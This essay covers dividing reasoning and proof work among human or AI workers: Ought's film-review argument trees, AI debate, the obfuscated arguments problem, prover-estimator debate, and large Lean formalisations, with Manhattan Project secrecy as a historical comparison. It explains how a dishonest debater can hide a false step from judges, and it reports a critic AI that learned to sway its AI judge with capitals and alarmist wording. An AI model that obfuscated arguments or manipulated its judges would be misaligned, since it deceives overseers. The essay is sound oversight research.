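In the experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then built a tree of evidence, with subclaims supporting the main claim and short quotations supporting each subclaim. Another expert added quotations that cast doubt on the argument.

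The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step at a time. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all its subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. It tested each claim with no evidence (depth 0), with quotations only (depth 1), and with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

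| Version of the argument | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 is based on only two accepted claims. At depth 2 the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

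These figures flatter the method. Ought had to choose how to combine the judges' estimates for each step and how high the result had to be. It fitted these settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The best setting at depth 2 used almost the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be above 23%. Other settings gave much worse results:

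| Estimate used for each step at depth 2 | Required level | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The results swung so much because the judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not tell whether depth 2 was better than depth 1, and some of the judges at depth 2 had more text to go on. Evans (2020) shared the findings with other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai replied that they did not seem very conclusive, and could find no report of the further experiments Ought had talked about.

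### "Slumming brats" and other mistakes

Ought also studied individual mistakes, using a setting under which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these words could reasonably think the activists were in high school. But the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, and the rest of the review makes this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them has graduated from college. Ought describes this pattern as a claim that is more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

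The expert who had to challenge this claim had read the whole review but could answer only with quotations of about 200 characters, and the evidence was scattered over a much longer text. A short explanation in the expert's own words might have been enough, and Ought recommended allowing such explanations in future. Someone giving tasks to AI workers could allow them from the start.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges did not notice that some of the evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had everything they needed to notice that the subclaims did not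 support the main claim, but missed it. So including a check of how the pieces fit together does not guarantee that people will do it well.

True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. For example, a review can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the same impression.

Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 wrong rejections. They gave too little evidence, worded claims ambiguously or made a subclaim more specific than necessary. These experts had read the whole review and chosen claims to suit a tree of this depth. So even people who know the whole context can write pieces that others cannot check properly, although Ought expected practice and feedback to help.

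### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, and their mistakes on different steps are independent. The probability that they accept every step of a sound argument is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for five steps and about 12% for 20 steps. To accept a sound 20-step argument nine times out of ten, they could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 190.

But the rule is good at stopping bad arguments. If one of the five steps is false and judges miss a false step 30% of the time, the argument passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.20.

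Splitting an argument into smaller steps helps only if the steps become easier to judge. If dividing each of the five steps in two halves the rate of wrong rejections from 10% to 5%, a sound argument survives with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. That is almost the same as the 0.59 for five steps, because doubling the number of steps cancels out the lower error rate.

Ought's best setting at depth 2 was even stricter than the rule. Each tree received about 32 judgments, and Ought used almost the lowest estimate for each step, so one very sceptical judge could get a true claim rejected.

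A majority vote among three judges would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and a sound five-step argument would then pass all its checks 87% of the time. But this assumes the judges err independently. A vote would have helped little in the Chinese example if most judges had overlooked the same gap. Votes among AI workers have the same limitation. Long chains of steps are much safer in computer-checked mathematics, where a program almost never rejects a valid step.

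### An argument whose false step nobody can find

In the cases so far, the judges could have found the false step by looking carefully or reading the review. With some arguments, even experts who know there is a false step cannot find it.

This problem came up in research on AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise capable AI systems. One AI defends an answer by splitting its argument into steps, and an opposing AI picks a step to dispute. The first AI splits that step again, and so on until the disputed step is small enough for a person to judge. The person sees only one path through the argument, so the method depends on the opponent being able to locate the mistake.

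In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can say where the mistake is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose somebody claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. (A number this size that isn't prime must have a factor below 90.) Trying the candidates shows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the second statement is false. Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so one of the two ranges must contain a factor, but no known method would find it in a reasonable time. An honest opponent can say that one of the two statements is false, but not which one.

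Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The defender picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false; otherwise, the first claim is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but a judge cannot tell which without settling A. The defender can then defend each claim in the same way, doubling the number of claims each round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

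Judges cannot reject every long argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano had written about 30 steps of one honest argument about physics, with less than half of the tree complete, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the conclusion. An opponent can also claim that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument checked in pieces if it is short enough for a random search to find a mistake, or if many mistakes would be needed to make the conclusion wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

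The same thing can happen without a dishonest debater. According to a reply in the discussion of the post, the equivalent in iterated amplification is a split that contains questions the AI cannot answer. A person may be unable to tell such a split from a good one without working through the entire tree. Someone who writes a plan in good faith could also have this problem if they give AI workers questions that the workers can only guess at.

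### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the false step. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and at the last level a person judges the answer. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she was right about the direction.

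Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little. If she hides the mistake in the same way at the next level, he is off by about one point. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim can earn more, because she can always choose the one where Bob's estimate is worst. The rewards grow from level to level, so catching a bad estimate at a later level makes up for what she lost earlier.

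But Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims have to be true, he can say that one is certainly false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, although his conclusion is completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

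For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and you accept what the majority finds. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. When every step has to be true, ρ equals the number of steps, so Ought's weakest-link rule becomes less stable with each added step.

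The proof rests on several other assumptions:

- An honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument.
- Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice. The amount needed rises exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so this number has to be small.
- The results hold on average over many questions, and Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it, which is safe but makes the method less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a good enough Bob exists. Their procedure for constructing him needs the right answers, so in practice he would have to come from training. The main theorem in the first version of their paper had an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected.

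### Later results

Some of the same researchers have since removed the restriction to averages. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it isn't, he chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. For example, Alice might claim that most papers in a field support her. If she counts two thirds of them as support and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those she counts must not support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing one. If she counts 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one could reverse the majority, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

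With three levels of such arguments, Bob's chance of exposing a lie is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions would expose it with 99% probability, while checking everything could mean looking at 99³ items, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A long argument in which every step matters therefore still takes a lot of work to check, unless the checker knows more about where mistakes are likely to be.

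In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The training did not work. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and in a sample debate the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about 50%. Guan and Hou argue that the failure was not only due to scale, but their largest model had eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the method was designed to solve. The result shows that the method is hard to train but leaves open whether it would solve that problem.

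Simpler debates have worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a Google DeepMind test in which one AI solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and an AI judge decided whether they were correct. Accuracy was lower with the judge alone than with training on the correct answers, and adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap. But the critic also learned to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's opening speech. The judges in both studies could read the whole solution, unlike Ought's judges, who saw only one step.

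## When the outline of the solution is known: puzzles and computer-checked proofs

A long chain of tasks can fail at any step, just as a long argument can. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed that keeping the tasks short can prevent such failures. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks, ordered by size, from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

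If a language model gets each move wrong with probability e, and its errors are independent, it gets all n moves right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that averages one error per 1,000 moves has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 moves right, but its chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. To have an even chance of finishing, it could average only about one error per 1.5 million moves.

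Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to separate workers, each a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each worker received the current position, the previous move and a method for choosing the next one. It returned its move and the new position, which went to the workers on the next step. Several workers answered each step independently, and an answer won as soon as it had three more votes than any other.

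We can see why this helps so much from the worst case, in which all the workers who are wrong give the same wrong answer. Swapping every vote in a run where the right answer wins by three gives a run where the wrong answer wins by three. The first run has three more right votes than wrong ones, so if each worker is right with probability p, it is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair of runs, so the odds that the right answer wins are p³ to (1 − p)³.

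At one error in 1,000, the odds are about a billion to one that each move is correct, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 99.9%. At one error in 100, that chance falls to 34%, but requiring a lead of four votes raises it to 99%.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Its workers' errors were mostly independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 of the steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds before an answer won. The researchers also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. About a tenth of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong.

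Voting would not have worked with long tasks. A worker averaging one error per 1,000 moves would get a list of 10,000 moves entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts, so two workers would almost never agree on the right list.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method. In a standard solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. A worker who knows this rule needs no other context. The researchers also decided in advance that one step would be one move. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one, although they note that models usually suggest this method themselves. They consider it an open question whether important problems have similar splits that somebody can find. The experiment is a good answer to the worry that small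 errors add up, but it is no evidence that people can split a problem they have not solved.

### Proof blueprints

Voting is unnecessary when a program can check each piece. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians usually plan a large Lean proof with a blueprint, a graph that shows which lemmas (intermediate results) depend on which others.

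Harth's exercise about the operator T on seven-dimensional space would need a very small blueprint:

- **Lemma A:** T multiplies some nonzero vector v by a real number λ.
- **Lemma B:** λ² + λ + 1 is positive for every real number λ.
- **Lemma C:** If T multiplies v by λ, then T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1.

In Lean you can state these lemmas, put a placeholder where each proof should go, and have the computer check that the three together imply the theorem. Three workers can then prove one lemma each without talking to each other. Any proof that Lean accepts will fit, because the rest of the proof depends only on the lemma's exact statement. Ought's film-review arguments had no such guarantee that the whole would be sound if each part was. But whoever wrote Lemma A had already thought of looking for an eigenvalue before the work was divided.

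Even with a published proof to follow, a blueprint is rarely complete at the start. The blog kirancodes.me follows one lemma through a project's graph. At first nobody could state the lemma because other definitions had to come first, but somebody eventually proved it. Lean also cannot check whether a lemma means what its writer intended. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that long projects fail when statements drift, dependencies tangle and a local repair damages distant work. In their system, separate AI agents build, audit, prove and repair the blueprint.

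### Twenty-two million questions

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, partly to find out how many people and programs could work on one piece of mathematics at the same time. The project studied laws about an operation ∘ that combines two things into one, such as the commutative law, which says that x ∘ y always equals y ∘ x. The participants took 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. That made 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

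One question is whether the commutative law implies the associative law, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. It does not, and averaging two numbers is a counterexample. The order of the two numbers makes no difference, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 8 gives 2, while averaging the average of 0 and 0 with 8 gives 4. Anyone can check this without knowing about the other questions. Some answers can also settle other questions, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

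Tao could split the problem this way without knowing any of the answers, since the project's goal was a complete table of them. Computer searches settled nearly all of the pieces within weeks, but a small remainder took months and needed new ideas from mathematicians. The participants finished the Lean proofs in April 2025.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Most theorems are not stated as a list of similar questions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

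The main steps came from mathematicians. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the agents followed a later exposition of Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument. A counterexample to the theorem would produce a curve with strange properties. Wiles's argument connects this curve to a modular form, a highly symmetrical function, and a theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is another modular form, of a kind that does not exist. For the opening step, the agents followed the blueprint of a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London.

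The agents themselves divided these steps into tens of thousands of statements. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one of the major theorems soon.

According to Anthropic, several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the group's laboratory, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could look up which statements were ready to work on and split a statement further if it was too hard.

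The plan changed throughout the run. On the fourth day, Claude noticed that a lemma depended on Ribet's theorem. Another agent had expected the lemma to take days, but the agents had estimated that the theorem would take months. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and proved the whole branch within three hours. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, but on the last day one reviewer passed a false lemma. Another agent found the mistake by computing a case that the reviewer had reasoned about but not computed.

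Working in isolation also led to duplication. In a later assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof's files are exact copies of statements in other files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The duplication makes the proof harder to read and maintain, but does not make it less correct.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One lead agent split the work among 999 helpers, and they finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with 59 milestones to prove on the way to the theorem, the definitions these needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They had less guidance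 while they worked, but more of the outline was already in Lean. The run is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can organise a very large team than that an AI can find the main steps.

Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to write a Lean proof of the theorem, called the first proof an extraordinary achievement. But he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports.

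### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math's staff took a larger part in planning their Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which they published in October 2026. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the project produced about 43 million lines of Lean.

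The most detailed account of the planning is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. On 1 October, Axiom drew up a first blueprint from the literature and existing Lean libraries, with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The agents began claiming tasks the next day and could pass parts of them on to other agents. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 139 papers and books as sources for the first blueprint and 715 for the finished project, so the first blueprint probably left out a good deal.

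Axiom soon found that agents were proving the wrong statements. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions.

On 13 October, progress almost stopped. Dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were too big and contained many unsolved smaller problems, so nobody could tell how much work was left. Axiom split them into smaller, more explicit tasks and required the agents to explain how the results would combine to prove the original statement.

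A third difficulty was that the published proof contained mistakes. Axiom had to resolve 34 notable ones. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, who had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads back to the same family. An agent found a counterexample. Walter's theorem was still true, but it had to be proved another way. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on these groups, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then proved a new result that completed the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that did not need the new result.

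AI could probably have drawn much of the first road map as well. The journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes an earlier project, led from Tsinghua University, on four theorems from the classification. Its system worked out from the papers which results depended on which, and passed doubtful cases to people. For one theorem, it found 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies, and the longest chain had 458 levels. No single person could produce a split on this scale, but the AI could recover it because mathematicians had already written the argument down.

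### Open problems that AI received whole

In 2026, AI also solved problems for which nobody had an outline. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. People's role in such work is easiest to see in the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which AI has solved.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the method of Liam Price, who studied some mathematics before dropping out of college. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. In January, he and a friend, Kevin Barreto, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem about when certain numbers divide others. The method separates solving from checking but does not divide the mathematics, so Price does not need to know what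 the solution will look like. He also cannot judge the results himself. Barreto used another AI tool to verify the January proof, and has helped find mathematicians to check others.

The best-known case is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed an upper limit in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. According to Quanta Magazine, other mathematicians became involved afterwards, to judge the proof and write a simpler version.

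Splitting this problem along the usual lines would probably have worked less well than handing it over whole. Someone trying to prove Erdős's limit would have assigned every worker to a proof that does not exist. Even someone who also planned a search for counterexamples would have had little reason to assign any of it to an expert in algebraic number theory.

People still did some preparation for the Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected them from scattered papers and worked out what Erdős had meant where the wording was unclear. Most attempts on them fail. A Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open problems (about 2.5%) that people had already written in formal logic. Nobody has tested whether it would have helped if people had split the other 344 well into smaller tasks.

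### How much the existing proof contributed

Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification required an enormous amount of work that the published proofs did not contain, and AI did most of it. But the published proofs contained the ideas that had been hardest to find. In 1993, a reviewer found a gap in Wiles's first version. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with Taylor, and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work. The Claude agents had the repaired argument from the start. Axiom's agents lacked a sound argument at one important point, so the company consulted the experts. These projects are therefore strong evidence that AI can fill in a known outline, even a very large one with errors in it, but only weak evidence about problems without one.

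The history of the classification of finite simple groups offers some evidence that an expert can usefully split a problem nobody has solved. Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan for the classification in 1972, when nobody had a proof. By then Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved, in 255 pages, a theorem that made the work possible. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one step had a gap that took another 1,221 pages to close in 2004. The people who carried out his plan were research mathematicians who could read each other's papers and spend years on a single step.

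## Putting the pieces together: the integrators of large projects

Some projects need almost nobody to fit the pieces together, because the planners settle everything before the work starts. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. France had adopted decimal measures, including for angles, which made the old trigonometric tables useless. He did not expect to live long enough to finish using the usual methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk from 1824, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at random, finding the chapter on how workers divide up pin-making, and deciding to manufacture logarithms the same way.

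| Group | Size | Work | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 4 or 5 | Worked out the formulas and some fundamental numbers | The theory behind the tables |
| Planners | 7 or 8 | Calculated the top row of each sheet | How to turn formulas into numbers |
| Computers | 70 or 80 | Filled in the other 99 rows | Addition and subtraction |

The people in the last group could manage with so little because they used the method of differences. For a table of squares that starts at 10, the planner writes down 100, the difference between this square and the next (21), and the amount that difference grows each time (2). The worker adds 21 to 100 to get 121 and adds 2 to 21 to get 23, then adds 23 to 121 to get 144. The worker can fill the whole sheet this way without knowing what a square is. Logarithms and sines need more columns of differences, and the last column is only roughly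 constant, so someone who understands the theory has to decide how many columns are enough.

The finished tables held about 2.3 million numbers, at most 1% of which came directly from formulas. The human computers did every calculation twice, and de Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people he considered least intelligent. He said the work took less than two years, but Peaucelle (2012) dates it from 1794 to 1797. The mathematician Charles Babbage later proposed replacing the computers with a machine. According to Daston (2018), Babbage used the project as his main proof that people can divide mental work just as they divide manual work.

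The proof holds for problems whose outline is known in advance. The mathematicians understood the tables completely before anyone filled in a sheet, no sheet depended on what another computer discovered, and a finished sheet only had to be put in the right place in the right volume.

### Groves's rule

On the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, the pieces of work depended on each other, but most workers were not allowed to know how. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, wrote in his memoirs that he made certain each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria, 2025). The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

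Groves defended this rule, known as compartmentalisation, as the heart of the project's security, because a spy in one place could learn only a little. He also thought it made people more efficient, since they got on with their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity about other people's. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components that Groves had to bring together. Groves left at least one way around the rule. He later testified that anyone who saw something that would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly, bypassing their superiors. But the rule limited what people understood, and therefore which delays they could report.

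Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted that its scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. In June 1943 he set out a policy on who could know what, which Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes as an attempt at a middle ground between the free exchange most of the scientists preferred and Groves's rule. Discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos was therefore fairly open, but strict barriers remained between Los Alamos and the other sites.

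This openness also gave Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, access to secrets that he passed to the Soviet Union. Groves's fear was reasonable, and someone who withholds context from an AI because they do not trust it makes a similar trade-off.

### The green water at Oak Ridge

The best-known story about the harm the rule caused comes from the lecture *Los Alamos From Below* by Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos at the time. Staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were learning to separate uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can explode, from ordinary uranium. They kept measuring the uranium-235 incorrectly, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army objected, but he eventually went.

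At the plant, Segrè saw people wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. He asked whether it wouldn't explode, which had not occurred to them.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman recalled that in water a hundredth of that amount could be enough to start a reaction, which would not be a bomb but could kill the people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons, and the workers at Oak Ridge knew that their uranium was in water. The danger came from the two facts together, just as the battery failures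 in the invented example came from the combination of an additive and a charging schedule.

Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely be kept together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes in the next room, against the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two people who each inspected one room could both have approved a dangerous arrangement.

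An officer at Oak Ridge told Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood the reasons for them. Oppenheimer had given him a warning to use if the plant's ablest technical people were missing from the meeting where he was to explain the danger. They were there, but Feynman used the warning to oppose the officer's order, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and began to redesign the plant. A rule about spacing boxes within a room would probably not have covered boxes in the room next door, but an engineer who knows why the spacing matters can work out that boxes on the other side of a wall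 matter too.

The engineers understood the danger, but their design still had a flaw. When Feynman came back a few months later, they showed him blueprints for a plant meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. Feynman could not read the symbols. To find out whether one of them stood for a valve, he pointed to it and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and found that he had pointed to a problem they had missed.

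Feynman told these stories about 30 years later, to entertain. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety measures, but the details depend on his memory.

### Telling the machine operators about the bomb

In Feynman's other story about secrecy, the scientists at Los Alamos talked openly among themselves but not with everyone who worked for them. A group of young soldiers with technical training predicted how a bomb would behave by running punched cards through IBM machines that could add, multiply and sort. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman recalled that they had completed only three problems in nine months when he took over. After Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the project to them, they completed nine problems in three months, an improvement Feynman attributed entirely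 to the explanation.

Histories of the laboratory support the speed-up but give more reasons for it. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, reports that the group went from less than one problem a month to 12 in four months, and attributes a major part of the improvement to running up to three problems at once. While one problem's cards were in the multiplier, another's could be in the sorter, and the operators used a different colour of card for each problem. By Feynman's figures the group became nine times as fast, and running problems in parallel could alone account for a factor of up to three. The group had also received better machines a few months earlier, and Feynman had replaced a supervisor who, by Feynman's account, had become fascinated by the machines and stopped supervising anybody.

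However, Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, credits the soldiers themselves with the coloured cards. They made another improvement when the laboratory urgently needed one result before the first test of the bomb. A problem was a pack of about 50 cards, and each trip around the machines moved the calculation forward by one step in time. A wrong number on one card spoiled the cards beside it on the next trip, and the error kept spreading. If it spread by one card in each direction on every trip, nine cards would be wrong after four trips. Previously the operators had gone back and repeated the work. Now they let the full pack continue and reran a small pack of about ten cards from around the error. The small pack moved faster, so it caught up and replaced the damaged cards.

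To invent this, the operators had to know how an error spreads from card to card, which a list of additions and multiplications does not show. But they did not have to know that they were working on a bomb. Feynman's lecture gave them a reason to work at night and also told them what the numbers meant, and we can't tell from his story how much each helped. An AI worker presumably does not need the motivation, but it may well be able to use the explanation of the numbers.

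Los Alamos also had a group of about 25 people, mostly women, who calculated by hand on desk machines. According to Lewis, nobody gave them a similar explanation, and they remained essential until the end of the war. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into simple operations on a printed form, much as de Prony's planners had. Most problems took a few days at most, and the scientist who had sent in the problem knew what to do with the answer. In late 1943, the group struggled to calculate how neutrons spread through an oddly shaped piece of uranium. Explaining the purpose would not have solved this, because the group could not do these calculations efficiently until the physicists found a suitable form for them in the summer of 1944.

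### Szilard's two and two

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, believed that secrecy had delayed the whole project. His main evidence comes from 1940 and 1941, before Groves arrived. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were working at Columbia University on a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Their colleague Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium-235, had orders not to discuss with them whether it could be produced in large amounts. As a result, Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), "we failed to put two and two together". No physicist could tell the government that a bomb would need only a practicable amount of uranium-235. British scientists, who were freer to talk to each other, pointed this out in 1941. Szilard told a Senate committee after the war that keeping the scientists apart had delayed the project by 18 months.

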